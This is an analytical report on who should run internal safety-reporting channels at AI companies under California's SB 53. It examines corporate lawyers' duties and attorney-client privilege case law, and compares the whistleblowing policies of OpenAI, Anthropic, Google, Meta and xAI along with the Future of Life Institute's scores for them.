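Each US state writes its own rules for lawyers, and most base them on models from the American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' association. The ABA's model for company lawyers is *Rule 1.13 Organization as Client* (2023). Under California's version, in the State Bar of California's *California Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026), the client is "the organization itself", acting through the directors, officers, employees or other constituents who oversee the particular legal work. The implicated executive and the researcher are both constituents, but neither is the client.

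A company can act only through people, so its lawyers usually take instructions from its executives. Simon (2016), in *Duties to Organizational Clients*, calls the mistake of conflating the organisation with its senior managers the "Managerialist Fallacy". In-house lawyers are especially prone to it because they regularly work for the same few executives and may owe their jobs to them. If an employee reports that an executive skipped a safety test, and that executive also oversees the legal work on model releases, the lawyer may end up taking instructions about the report from the person accused in it.

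The lawyer also owes the duty of confidentiality to the company. It covers whatever the lawyer learns in the course of the work, from any source, including the researcher's report. Only the company, not the researcher, can consent to the lawyer disclosing that information.

The rules on conflicts of interest do little to help the researcher. Under California's Rule 1.7, lawyers need the client's informed written consent if there is a significant risk that their own interests, or their relationship with someone else, will materially limit their work for the client. A general counsel (the company's chief lawyer) who approved skipping the test would have such an interest. Even a professional relationship with a witness requires written disclosure to the client. But the client is the company, so the company receives the disclosure and decides whether to consent, and the researcher may never hear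 of the conflict.

The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 1.13 Organization as Client* discusses a similar situation, in which a chief executive asks the company's lawyer to investigate a marketing director with whom the lawyer works closely. Under the guidance, the lawyer should consider explaining to the director who the client is. That explanation is fair to the director, but it doesn't address an employee's fear that the lawyer will go easy on a colleague.

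### What the lawyer owes the researcher

If the researcher's report reaches an in-house lawyer through the web form, the lawyer must be honest with the researcher but does not owe them loyalty. Under Rule 4.3, if the researcher has no lawyer, the in-house lawyer may not claim or imply to be disinterested, and must make reasonable efforts to correct that impression if the researcher has it. If the two sides' interests conflict, the in-house lawyer may not give the researcher any legal advice except to find a lawyer. Rule 1.13(f) also requires the in-house lawyer to explain who the client is once they know, or reasonably should know, that the company's interests are adverse to the employee's.

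These duties suit a conversation better than an anonymous form. The researcher types the report before any lawyer can explain anything, and a page headed "Raise a concern" could easily suggest that a neutral office will read it. A company could correct that impression with a sentence at the top of the form stating that its lawyers read the reports and represent only the company. Some employees would then decide not to report, which suggests that without the sentence they would have reported under a false impression.

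Information also passes mostly from the employee to the company's lawyer. The Oregon State Bar explains that interviewing employees does not make them the lawyer's clients, and that the lawyer may not share information about the matter with them unless the company authorises it or another exception applies. SB 53 requires monthly updates, so a company must authorise some disclosure. A cautious lawyer would probably still write as little as the statute allows, because the researcher might later use the update in court.

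### The interview and the notes

The lawyer now asks the researcher to come in for an interview. *Attorney-client privilege* is the right to keep communications with a lawyer out of evidence if they were made to seek or give legal advice. The leading case on how it works inside a company is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981).

In 1976, accountants found that a foreign subsidiary of the drug manufacturer Upjohn had made payments to foreign officials. The general counsel, Gerard Thomas, sent a questionnaire to the company's foreign managers, and he and outside lawyers interviewed them and about 33 other people. Upjohn voluntarily sent the SEC a report on some of the payments and gave the IRS a copy. The IRS then demanded the questionnaires and the interview notes.

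An appeals court had limited attorney-client privilege to senior people who could act on the lawyers' advice, partly because it feared that a broader privilege would create a "zone of silence" around corporate affairs. The Supreme Court rejected that limit, reasoning that junior and middle-level employees often have the facts a lawyer needs, and that a lawyer who cannot speak to them in confidence cannot advise the company properly. The privilege therefore covered what Upjohn's employees had told its lawyers.

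The privilege did not cover the facts. The IRS remained free to question the same employees, and had already interviewed about 25 of them. In the example, a state investigator could ask the researcher whether the results were in the folder, and the researcher could not refuse to answer merely because they had already told the company's lawyer. But the investigator could not make the researcher recount the conversation with the lawyer. A researcher who wants to keep the facts separate from that conversation can write down what they saw, and when they saw it, before the lawyer interviews them.

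In *Upjohn*, the Court relied on the fact that the employees knew the lawyers were questioning them so that the company could get legal advice. The decision does not prescribe a warning, but lawyers have since developed a standard "Upjohn warning" for the start of an interview. The lawyer explains that they represent the company, not the employee, that the conversation is privileged, and that the privilege belongs to the company, which may waive it and pass on what the employee said without asking the employee. Many lawyers also tell the employee to keep the conversation confidential, which can itself deter reports to the authorities.

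According to the official comment to Michigan's version of the rule, *Mich. R. Prof'l. Cond. 1.13*, such a warning might be essential to prevent unfairness when a lawyer is looking into possible illegality. For example, the researcher might mention, to show how carefully they checked, that they copied some test logs to a personal laptop. The researcher can't stop the lawyer from telling the executive, and the company may now have a new ground for dismissal.

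The company also controls the lawyer's notes. They are usually protected by privilege and also as *work product*, meaning material a lawyer prepares with litigation in mind. *Upjohn* gave especially strong protection to notes of what witnesses said, because those notes reveal what the lawyer thought important. The researcher has no general right to a copy, even of notes of their own interview.

### Investigations that the law requires

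A company might have less right to keep an investigation secret when a statute requires it to have a reporting process, since it would then be investigating to comply with the law and not to get legal advice. A federal trial judge took roughly that view in a case against Kellogg Brown & Root (KBR), a military contractor. Harry Barko, a former employee, alleged that KBR and its subcontractors had inflated costs and taken kickbacks in wartime Iraq, and he asked for the files of KBR's internal investigation. The judge ordered KBR to hand them over because regulations and company policy had required the investigation.

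The D.C. Circuit's *In re Kellogg Brown & Root, Inc* (2014) reversed this ruling. It held that privilege applies if obtaining or giving legal advice was "one of the significant purposes" of the investigation, even if a regulation also required the investigation. Non-lawyers had conducted many of the interviews, but privilege still applied because they were working at the direction of the legal department. McGuireWoods' *District of Columbia Circuit Court Dramatically Expands Privilege Protection for Internal Corporate* points out that it applied even though the interviewers had not given the classic Upjohn warning. The warning therefore protects employees less than it seems to, since a company can omit it and still withhold the investigation's records as privileged.

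A claim under SB 53 would normally go to a California court, which would apply the state's own law of privilege. Under that law, privilege depends on whether the dominant purpose of the lawyer's work was legal, a stricter test than whether a legal purpose was one significant purpose among several. In *City of Petaluma v. Superior Court* (2016), the California Court of Appeal nonetheless protected the report of an outside lawyer who only investigated the facts and gave no advice on what to do, because her dominant purpose was to provide legal services in anticipation of litigation. A routine check on missing test results, made because SB 53 requires a process, might not be privileged. No known ruling has decided this, and a company that wants secrecy has a strong incentive to put a lawyer in charge early and to mention litigation in the first email.

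### After the company dismisses the researcher

Three months later the company dismisses the researcher and cites a reorganisation. The researcher hires a lawyer and sues for retaliation. The department that received the researcher's report now defends the company in the lawsuit.

Once the company's lawyers know that the researcher has a lawyer, Rule 4.2 forbids them to discuss the case with the researcher without that lawyer's consent. The rule also bars the researcher's lawyer from informally approaching the executive, or the team member who skipped the test, since that person's conduct could make the company liable. The lawyer can still question both under oath in a deposition, and can more easily approach a colleague who only overheard a remark about the test.

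The researcher can use the lawsuit to seek the test logs, the release checklist and the emails in which engineers discussed the missing results. These are ordinary business records, and sending them to a lawyer does not make them secret. The interview notes are harder to obtain. McGuireWoods' *Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025) describes a former deputy sheriff in Colorado who sought the notes of a county lawyer who had investigated her complaint. She argued that the notes were mostly factual, but a federal court refused her request in September 2025. It held that she could question the witnesses herself but could not have the record of what they had told the lawyer.

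California courts make an exception to privilege when an employer uses its investigation as a defence. It goes back to the California Court of Appeal's *Wellpoint Health Networks, Inc. v. Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (1997). In a later case, an employee named Paknad sued her employer, Intuitive, for sexual harassment, discrimination and retaliation. Intuitive repeatedly emphasised the quality and independence of its investigations while refusing to produce the full reports, according to Mastagni Law (2026), a firm writing for public safety unions. The California Court of Appeal held in *Paknad v. Superior Court* (2024) that Intuitive had waived the privilege by putting the investigations at issue. Manatt's *California Appeals Court* recounts that Intuitive then produced the reports but blacked out all of the investigator's factual findings, and that the trial judge accepted this.

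In April 2026 the appeals court ruled again, in Paknad's favour. According to Proskauer's *From Best Practice to Exhibit A* (2026), written for employers, the waiver covers the factual findings and information about the scope or adequacy of the investigations. Before each ruling, the appeals court had turned Paknad away, and it heard the dispute only after the state's Supreme Court intervened.

*Paknad* would help the researcher only if the company chose to rely on its investigation. The company will probably have to disclose the investigation if it defends the dismissal by arguing that a thorough inquiry found the report baseless, but it can withhold it if it argues only that it cut the post to save money. The researcher is therefore most likely to see the investigation when the company thinks the findings help its defence. Timing also mattered in *City of Petaluma*, where the lawyer investigated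 after the employee had left, so the city could not use the investigation as a defence and did not waive privilege.

Federal courts can be less generous to employees. In the case behind the D.C. Circuit's second *In re Kellogg Brown & Root* ruling (2015), KBR told the trial court that it had investigated the alleged kickbacks, that it reports violations when it finds reasonable grounds, and that it had made no report in this case. The trial judge thought KBR was inviting the court to infer that the investigation had found nothing, and had therefore waived the privilege. The appeals court disagreed that this was a waiver.

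A company whose lawyers run the SB 53 channel will want to show that its process is reasonable by pointing to how it handled actual reports. Under the California rule, doing so may expose the files that the company tried to protect by putting its lawyers in charge. A company can show that its process is reasonable without exposing those files if it keeps an ordinary, non-privileged record of when each report arrived, who assessed it and what happened next.

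### Where the company's interests and the researcher's part

For much of the process, the company and the researcher want the same thing. If the company promised the test in its published framework, a competent lawyer would want it done before the release so that the company avoids a penalty. The company and the researcher also both benefit if the board hears of the problem. The company's lawyer is often best placed to tell an angry executive not to fire someone who has just made a report, because the lawyer knows what a retaliation suit costs.

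The interests of the researcher and the company clearly conflict once the researcher has a claim against the company. The lawyer who took the report must not help the researcher prove retaliation, and may have to advise the company on how to defeat the claim.

They also differ over whether to tell the state. According to LawAI, SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A skipped test alone is not such an incident, so a lawyer could correctly advise the company that it need not tell anyone. Volunteering the results of an investigation can also expose them to the company's opponents in court. Proskauer's *McKesson HBOC, Inc. v. Superior Court, 115 Cal. App. 4th 1229 (2004)* describes a company whose lawyers gave their findings to federal prosecutors and the SEC under confidentiality agreements.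 California's courts held that this waived the findings' legal protection, so Merrill Lynch, the company's opponent in other litigation, could demand the documents. The ruling gives a lawyer a sound reason to advise against sharing findings, even with a regulator that the company trusts.

The conflict between them is less obvious when the danger breaks no law. Suppose the framework never promised this particular test, but the researcher thinks the release is reckless without it. The official comment to California's Rule 1.13 puts decisions about policy and operations, "including ones entailing serious risk", outside the lawyer's province. The lawyer may still take an important matter to the board but has no duty to do so. A lawyer who checks reports only for violations could therefore close the cases that SB 53 added to California's whistleblower protections.

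Finally, an investigation can create liability by reaching a conclusion. The researcher needs a memo finding that the executive knowingly skipped a promised test, but the company would be very reluctant to produce that memo in court. Privilege lowers the risk that it will have to, but doesn't remove it, as Intuitive learned. A careful lawyer might give the conclusion orally, or frame the inquiry so narrowly that the question never comes up.

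### The case for letting lawyers own the channel

The first argument for having the legal department run the reporting channel is that lawyers have a duty most other channel owners lack. Under California's Rule 1.13(b), a lawyer who knows that someone in the company is breaking the law in a way that is attributable to the company, and who knows or should know that this is likely to injure the company substantially, must act in the company's best lawful interest. Ordinarily that means referring the matter to higher authority, and if necessary to the highest, which is usually the board. If the matter is serious or urgent enough, the comment to the rule allows the lawyer to do this without speaking to the executive first. A lawyer who believes the company fired them for referring the matter upward must still make sure that the highest authority learns of the firing. Willful breach can lead to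 professional discipline, so a lawyer who buries the researcher's report may lose their career, while a compliance manager may lose only their job.

The second argument is that privilege produces better investigations. In *Upjohn*, the government argued that fear of liability would drive companies to consult lawyers anyway. The Court replied that without privilege the depth and quality of their investigations would suffer. This is plausible for a skipped test. An executive who expects every draft and interview note to reach a plaintiff has a reason not to ask for an inquiry. Under privilege, the lawyer can write frankly to the board that the company broke its promise and should delay the release, and the public benefits from the delay even if it never sees the memo.

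Lawyers are also useful because they know the law, and someone has to recognise within hours that a report describes a critical safety incident, that a public statement has become false, or that a planned reassignment would count as retaliation. A safety engineer may understand the biology of the missing test far better than a lawyer and still miss a 24-hour deadline. Lawyers' professional rules also forbid them to knowingly make false statements of material fact to the researcher or to pretend to be neutral, and a personnel department may not have such standards.

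### What the duty to refer upward leaves out

The duty to go to the board is narrow. The lawyer must actually know of the conduct, and an empty folder and a rumour do not amount to knowledge. The likely injury must be to the company, so harm to the public counts only if it leads to lawsuits, penalties or lost business for the company. According to the Daily Journal, California's 2018 revision required both a violation attributable to the company and likely substantial injury to it, apparently in part so that lawyers would have to escalate less often. The Daily Journal explained that frequent escalation could make lower-ranking staff distrust the lawyers. Rule 5.2 also lets a junior lawyer who reads the web form follow a supervising lawyer's reasonable answer to an arguable question of duty. If that supervisor is the general counsel who advises the executive, the report may go no further,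 even though no one has broken a rule.

California's limits on disclosure are a more serious objection. Suppose the lawyer tells the board the full story and the directors release the model anyway. The American Bar Association's model rule lets a lawyer in that position reveal confidential information if the board fails to address a clear violation of law, but only as far as necessary to prevent substantial injury to the organisation. California's rule does not allow this and expressly forbids revealing the client's protected information, though the lawyer may resign. The District of Columbia also declined to adopt the wider permission, according to the D.C. Bar. The model rule itself withholds the permission from a lawyer whose job was to investigate the alleged violation, so a lawyer who ran the inquiry could not use it in any state that copied the rule exactly.

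California still has one exception, which lets a lawyer disclose confidential information to prevent a criminal act that the lawyer reasonably believes is likely to cause death or substantial bodily harm. The harm need not be imminent. But disclosure is ordinarily a last resort and is never required, and the lawyer must first try to persuade the client not to commit the act, if that is reasonable. The exception is narrower than the ABA's general confidentiality rule, which allows disclosure to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury even if no crime is involved. Skipping a safety test is not obviously a crime, even if the model might later harm many people.

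When a company's lawyers own the reporting channel, the person who knows most about the danger is therefore the one least free to warn anyone outside. If a covered safety engineer owned the channel independently of the lawyers, SB 53 would protect that engineer for taking a well-founded concern to the Attorney General. The researcher still has the same right, but usually knows much less than the channel owner does after a month of interviews.

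The argument from candour also depends on treating the company's candour and the researcher's as the same. Privilege encourages the company to be frank with its lawyers. It doesn't protect a researcher who worries about what the executive will learn, because the lawyer may share everything with whoever directs the work for the company. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) reports that, for much the same reason, the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, advises insiders to be wary of channels that a legal department handles. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, calls control by the legal team a structural conflict of interest.

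A company can get most of the benefits of involving lawyers without having them run the reporting channel. Someone else could receive the report, ask the lawyers whether a deadline applies, and bring them in when the company needs advice, which would still be privileged. The company could no longer place every report and every factual inquiry under privilege from the first day, but a process meant to inform its leadership does not seem to need that.

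### Other possible owners

The main alternatives still involve a conflict of interest, but in different places. One is an *ombudsperson*, someone outside the chain of command who hears concerns in confidence and helps people decide what to do, usually without formally investigating.

| Channel owner | Conflict that the arrangement removes | Conflict that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance function separate from legal | Receiving the report and defending the company against its author | Executives may still set the department's pay and budget |
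| Outside counsel hired by the board | Taking instructions from the implicated executive | The client is still the company, and the firm may want more of its business |
| Board committee | Dependence on executives for promotion | Directors may have approved the decision, and they rely on staff for information |
| Ombudsperson | Pressure to build a legal defence while listening | The company pays the ombudsperson, who usually cannot stop a release |
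| Outside hotline provider | The company's direct control over the first record of the report | The company chooses who receives the report and what happens next |

A separate compliance function seems the natural choice for a large company, but its head would need to report to the board and have authority to open an inquiry without the general counsel's permission. Separation on an organisation chart isn't enough, because under *Kellogg Brown & Root*, if compliance staff conduct interviews at the lawyers' direction, privilege can cover their work as though the lawyers had done it. AIWI raised a related doubt about OpenAI, which has given its compliance team a larger role in handling reports, because the policy does not make clear how independent the team is of the legal department and the executives.

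Outside counsel is better suited to a small number of grave reports than to every report made through the channel. If directors who took no part in the release decision hire a firm that does no other work for the company, the executive loses control of the inquiry. The investigator is then less likely to protect the executive, but the researcher still has no lawyer of their own. Under *City of Petaluma*, the firm's report may also stay secret even if the firm only establishes the facts. The board could reduce this problem by deciding at the outset to give the researcher and the regulator a factual summary, though its lawyers would have a reason to object under *McKesson*.

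A committee of directors has the authority to delay a release, which the other owners probably lack. But it probably can't read a technical report on the day it arrives. Directors meet only periodically, and the general counsel often helps prepare their papers, so the committee needs to receive the raw reports directly and have someone with the technical skill to assess them. Directors may also worry about liability if a report shows that they ignored earlier warnings.

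An ombudsperson is most useful before anyone files a report. The researcher could ask whether an empty folder is worth reporting, and how to report it, without setting off an investigation. But an ombudsperson who keeps no record and passes nothing on cannot supply the monthly updates and quarterly reports that SB 53 requires, so the company would need another channel. An outside hotline can log when a report arrives and relay questions to an anonymous author, but if its contract sends every message to the general counsel, the lawyers still effectively control the channel.

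A workable arrangement would probably combine several of these. An outside provider could take the researcher's report and immediately send it to a compliance head and a designated director, leaving out anyone it implicates. Lawyers would advise on deadlines and violations, but those who defend the company in employment disputes would have no access to the researcher's identity unless the researcher brought a claim. Everyone handling the report would still depend on the company for fees or salary, so the researcher would also need a protected way to go to the state.

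## What AI companies' published reporting policies promise

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a policy on internal reporting, and neither made the legal department the channel owner. A researcher at either company can find out who will open a report and what the company promises to do with it, but a policy can't show whether the channel owner will stand up to an executive or what has happened to people who reported before.

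OpenAI published its current policy on January 12, 2026. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive that same month, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The policy forbids retaliation, but its text does not show who is right. By October, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) was citing OpenAI's latest firings as evidence of the risks of self-policing.

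The promises are also legally weak. AIWI warns that an internal policy gives employees no enforceable rights unless the policy expressly grants them and the employment contract doesn't disclaim them. American technology companies mostly employ people at will, which leaves management free to dismiss them. If a company misses its own deadline, the researcher probably has no remedy unless a statute sets the same deadline.

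### OpenAI's move from Legal to Compliance

In October 2024, after a public row over its exit agreements, OpenAI became the first frontier AI company to publish its reporting policy. The three-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) let employees go to a manager, human resources, any member of the legal team, or the Integrity Line, a 24-hour hotline that accepted anonymous reports. The legal team also ran the email address for concerns and answered questions about the policy. OpenAI set no deadlines and offered feedback only case by case, to people who had given their names. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* (December 2025) criticised the legal team's role as a conflict of interest.

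The 2024 policy divided reports into two kinds. Investigators handled misconduct, and some categories went to the board's audit committee. Concerns about business or policy decisions, including product launches, went to "the appropriate teams who have responsibility" for the subject. If a researcher reported that a launch was reckless, the policy would therefore have sent the concern to the people in charge of the launch.

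OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) puts the Compliance team in charge of the reporting channel. Compliance manages the Integrity Line, tracks each concern, consults experts on the subject and tells the reporter the outcome "to the extent appropriate". OpenAI says it chose Compliance because the team does this coordinating work. It does not mention independence from the lawyers or disclose whom the head of Compliance reports to. Employees may still report misconduct to Legal, and OpenAI's announcement of the new policy (2026) lists Legal among the teams that handle reported violations.

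The new procedure is a clear improvement for reports of misconduct. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, and it checks for conflicts of interest before choosing an investigator. It promises an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. After some investigations, including those into retaliation, it may contact the reporter again 30 to 45 days later to ask whether anyone has retaliated. The procedure is less reassuring about who decides the outcome. The investigator reports the findings to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline, but OpenAI doesn't explain who that is when the accused is a senior executive.

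### The separate track for safety concerns

These deadlines would help the researcher less than they seem to, because OpenAI applies them only to misconduct. It has a separate track for "AI Safety Concerns", which include any good-faith concern that its models or products could harm customers, third parties or society. Compliance reviews such a concern with experts and tells the reporter when the review has ended, but the review is "not considered a formal investigation in nature". For these concerns, OpenAI sets no deadline for acknowledging the report, giving an update or finishing the review, and it doesn't mention a check for conflicts of interest.

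Its purpose is also different. Compliance must determine whether the right decision makers have made, or are making, a safety decision with enough information. If it concludes that they have, it can stop there. Otherwise it can take the matter to senior leadership, to the Safety Advisory Group (an internal body whose advice leadership can override) or to the board's Safety and Security Committee.

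Suppose the implicated executive had authority over testing and knew what the missing test was for. Compliance could then close the matter by finding that the right person had decided with enough information, even though that person was the subject of the complaint.

OpenAI says it has a separate track because safety concerns are often "high context" and best resolved in the ordinary course of research and product work. The extra channel is meant to bring concerns to decision-makers, though OpenAI warns that good-faith disagreements will sometimes remain. This reasoning has some merit, because researchers at an AI company disagree every day about whether a safeguard is good enough, and they would probably argue less freely if each disagreement became an accusation with interviews and findings. The track also covers dangers that break no rule. Under the 2024 policy, these went back to the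 responsible team, but now Compliance at least looks at them first.

But that track is a poor fit for a report of a skipped test. OpenAI's policy lists noncompliance with the company's published safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, as an example of a safety concern. It also lists violations of AI safety law and intentional violations of the company's safety policies as misconduct. Since a breach of the framework also violates SB 53, the researcher's report belongs on both tracks, and OpenAI gives no rule for choosing between them. Compliance will presumably choose, and its choice determines whether anyone formally investigates.

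SB 53 also requires monthly updates on the status of the company's investigation. This requirement is awkward for OpenAI, which has declared that its review is not an investigation. OpenAI could avoid most of this difficulty by treating every reported breach of its Preparedness Framework as misconduct.

### What happened to confidentiality

In the policy's appendix for the European Union, OpenAI adopts the rule in Article 16 of the European directive that a reporter must consent before anyone beyond authorised staff learns their identity. OpenAI also designates Compliance as the "impartial function" that European law requires.

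OpenAI makes a weaker promise to employees in California. It shares what they report, including names, with a limited number of people on a "strict need-to-know basis". The company decides who needs to know, and an executive who has to answer an allegation might seem to qualify. OpenAI already has a consent rule, so it can hardly consider one unworkable.

OpenAI's 2026 policy also omits a 2024 rule that prohibited personnel from "seeking out the identity" of anyone who reported anonymously through the Integrity Line. SB 53 has no such rule either. OpenAI now says instead that it cannot use the hotline's metadata to work out who wrote a report. That assurance is useful against a curious administrator, but not against an executive who knows that only five people were expecting the test results. The executive's search might still violate the general ban on retaliation if it was meant to discourage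 reports, but the researcher would have to show that intent. It is unclear why OpenAI dropped the 2024 rule.

The standard for protection may also have become a little stricter. The 2024 policy protected people who raised concerns in good faith, even if the concerns later proved unsubstantiated. The 2026 policy defines good faith as a "reasonable belief", whereas SB 53 requires only an honest belief from someone who uses the anonymous channel. This probably makes little practical difference for safety concerns, because the researcher needs only a reasonable belief that the concern should be looked at further, and an empty folder surely supports that belief.

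### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's reports go to an executive much closer to the work, the Responsible Scaling Officer. This officer oversees how the company carries out its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary safety framework. In a 2024 post, *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy*, the company announced that employees could report concerns about the RSP to this officer anonymously. It published the reporting policy itself in December 2025.

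AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that the published policy covers only suspected breaches of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anonymous reports go through NAVEX, an outside hotline provider, to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at that time was Jared Kaplan. Reports about the officer go to Anthropic's President instead. NAVEX therefore protects the reporter's identity but does not influence what happens to the report.

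Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026. In its survey answers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit grades AI companies on safety, Anthropic said the revision added reporting channels and a way to make informal inquiries about possible breaches, and aligned the text with version 3.0 of the RSP. The officer is still the default investigator, with a bypass for reports that accuse the officer, and the board receives quarterly updates. Anthropic also told the Institute that a broader internal policy, which it has not published, covers violations of law, company policies and its standards.

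An informal inquiry does not trigger an investigation, so it offers the researcher much of what an ombudsperson would. The risk is that someone in the company then knows who is worried and about what, while the company can truthfully say it received no report. A researcher who wants the monthly updates that SB 53 requires should say, preferably in writing, that the conversation is a disclosure.

The harder problem is that the Responsible Scaling Officer may investigate decisions they helped make. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the officer and the chief executive made the final decision on whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. If the officer still has that power under version 3.4 (2026), in force since July 8, the person who approved a release also judges complaints about it by default.

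Like SB 53's exception for accused officers, the bypass helps only someone who knows whom to accuse. A report that names nobody goes to the officer, who may have approved the release assuming the missing results existed. It would be better for the bypass to depend on the report's subject, so that any concern about a release the officer approved went to someone else. The President is also an imperfect substitute, since a President may well have taken part in a major release decision.

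There is still a good argument for Anthropic's choice. The officer knows the framework and the tests, and has the standing to demand answers from the team. If the results were just misplaced, the officer might find them in an hour, while a compliance department would first have to find an expert to consult. With the release a week away, that speed matters a lot. A company could keep that speed by having the officer answer technical questions while someone else was responsible for the report and decided when to close it.

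A channel for reporting breaches of a framework also covers only what the framework requires. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticised version 3.0 of the RSP for replacing a commitment to pause unilaterally with one to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. An employee who thought Anthropic should have paused could once have reported a breach, but now probably could not under the published policy. OpenAI's definition of a safety concern, by contrast, would not narrow if the company cut commitments from its framework.

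### How the two policies compare with SB 53

AIWI had given OpenAI's leadership its criticisms of the 2024 policy and discussed them with the company. When the new version appeared, AIWI judged that OpenAI had at least partly met 8 of its 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical: the stronger role for Compliance, the separate category for safety concerns, and the deadlines.

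AIWI disclosed its role as an adviser and OpenAI's claim that it had begun the revision before receiving the criticisms. An adviser judging how far a company took its advice has some reason to see progress, but AIWI's remaining criticisms are specific and severe, so its assessment doesn't seem biased in OpenAI's favour. The assessment is arguably too generous about the deadlines, which it credits without noting that they don't apply to safety concerns. It fairly describes the policy as the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies, though the only other published policy is Anthropic's partial one.

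AIWI found four things that SB 53 requires and that OpenAI's policy does not expressly promise:

- monthly updates for the reporter throughout an investigation;
- quarterly reports to officers and directors;
- a yearly notice to employees of their rights under the Act;
- a separate procedure when a report accuses senior leadership.

The last item overstates the statute, whose narrow exception for accused officers and directors doesn't require a separate procedure. OpenAI may do all four in practice, and SB 53 doesn't require it to describe them publicly. But employees have to rely on what they can read when deciding whether to report.

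OpenAI goes well beyond the Act in one respect, by opening the channel to all its personnel, including interns and contractors, so the product engineer who noticed the missing results could use it too. AIWI reads this as a sign that OpenAI treats every employee as a covered employee, but it may equally mean that OpenAI preferred to run one channel instead of two.

The table compares the two policies with the candidate requirements drawn from other laws and standards. The Anthropic column covers only its policy on breaches of the RSP, and the company's broader internal policy may fill some of the gaps.

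| Requirement | OpenAI, January 2026 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Compliance team | Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Bypass for accused persons | Conflict check before assigning a misconduct report; none mentioned for safety concerns | Another recipient if the report accuses the officer |
| Deadlines | Two business days to acknowledge and 30 days for an update, for misconduct only | None identified in the Future of Life Institute's scoring |
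| Confidentiality | Need-to-know sharing; consent rule only in the EU | Anonymous outside hotline, and confidentiality for named reporters |
| Technical expertise | Compliance consults experts | The officer oversees the framework |
| Appeal | None | None |
| Records | Compliance tracks each concern; no retention period | No retention period |
| Board access | Possible referral to two board committees | Quarterly updates |

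Neither company lets the researcher appeal. If Compliance at OpenAI closed a researcher's concern as a business decision, the researcher could not demand that the Safety and Security Committee look at it. OpenAI does state plainly that employees may go to an outside authority at any time without telling the company first, and it names the California Attorney General's hotline.

### What Google, Meta and xAI disclose

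Of the nine companies the Future of Life Institute assessed on evidence collected up to June 3, 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published a whistleblowing policy. No other frontier developer is known to have published one since.

Google publishes a code of conduct that tells employees where to take concerns and forbids retaliation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) recorded that Google DeepMind had no public policy and had not explained why. In the Institute's survey that autumn, however, Google said it had a public policy, linked to the code, and added that several internal policies also cover whistleblowing. It apparently also claimed the most generous timetable of any company, with acknowledgement within 7 days, an update within 30, an outcome within 90, and a right to escalate inside and outside the company if it missed a deadline.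 If that is accurate, Google's employees have better deadlines than OpenAI's, but a prospective employee cannot check whether it is.

Meta told the Institute in 2026 that it has a comprehensive whistleblower and complaint policy, available to its own personnel and summarised in its code of conduct. It was also developing an AI protocol covering breaches of its safety framework and any "specific and substantial danger" from catastrophic risk, a phrase that also appears in SB 53. Employees will be able to report confidentially or anonymously. All reports will ultimately go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk.

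That design has the flaw that critics of SB 53 feared. Such reports will probably concern the Chief AI Officer's decisions more often than any other executive's, and Meta's description includes no way to bypass that officer. Meta could fix this before it finishes the protocol, but it is odd that the protocol was still unfinished five months after SB 53 took effect. If Meta is a large frontier developer, it must have been relying on its general hotline to satisfy the Act.

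xAI has stated that its employees can raise imminent threats to public safety with government agencies. It has published no policy, and its answers to the 2025 survey describe a thin one. Its compliance or legal department oversees the channel, and employees can report to the general counsel, the personnel department, a manager or a public authority. xAI accepts anonymous reports but specified no technical measures to protect the people who make them, and it set no timetable. On these answers, the researcher's report at xAI would most likely reach a company lawyer or someone in the researcher's own chain of command.

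### What the scores measure

The Future of Life Institute also scores each company's whistleblowing policy on 29 items, each from 0 to 10. It took most of the items from ISO 37002, the International Chamber of Commerce's guidelines, and the European directive, and added some on AI safety. The items fall into five groups, and a company's overall score is the average of its five group averages. An item gets zero if the Institute has no information about it. The Institute published one set of scores in November 2025 and another in July 2026.

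| Company | Overall, November 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Investigation standards, November 2025 | Investigation standards, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 | 1 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 | 2 | 6 |
| Google | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3 | 5 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 | 1 | 2 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

Some of the score changes reflect changes the companies made. OpenAI's score for investigation standards tripled mainly because the company introduced deadlines, and Anthropic gained ten points on accessibility by publishing its policy. It is less clear that Meta's rise reflects a change at the company. The published answers to the 2025 survey included none from Meta, which did answer in 2026, and its score on AI-specific protections rose from 0 to 8 although its AI protocol was still in development. xAI's score didn't change because the Institute reused the previous year's answers.

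The best evidence that the scores are rough is that Google's overall score rose by 0.7 even though Google reported no changes since the previous survey. OpenAI's rose by only 0.6 after it replaced a three-page policy with a thirteen-page one. OpenAI also moved its reporting channel out of the legal team, yet its score for having an impartial recipient fell from 6 to 3.

A few of the scores conflict with the companies' policies. In July the Institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way reporting, although OpenAI's Integrity Line offers it. It also gave Anthropic zero for a separate route for reports about executives, although Anthropic has a way to bypass its Responsible Scaling Officer. Each item is worth up to a quarter of a point in the overall score. Only 0.3 points separate Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so their order means very little.

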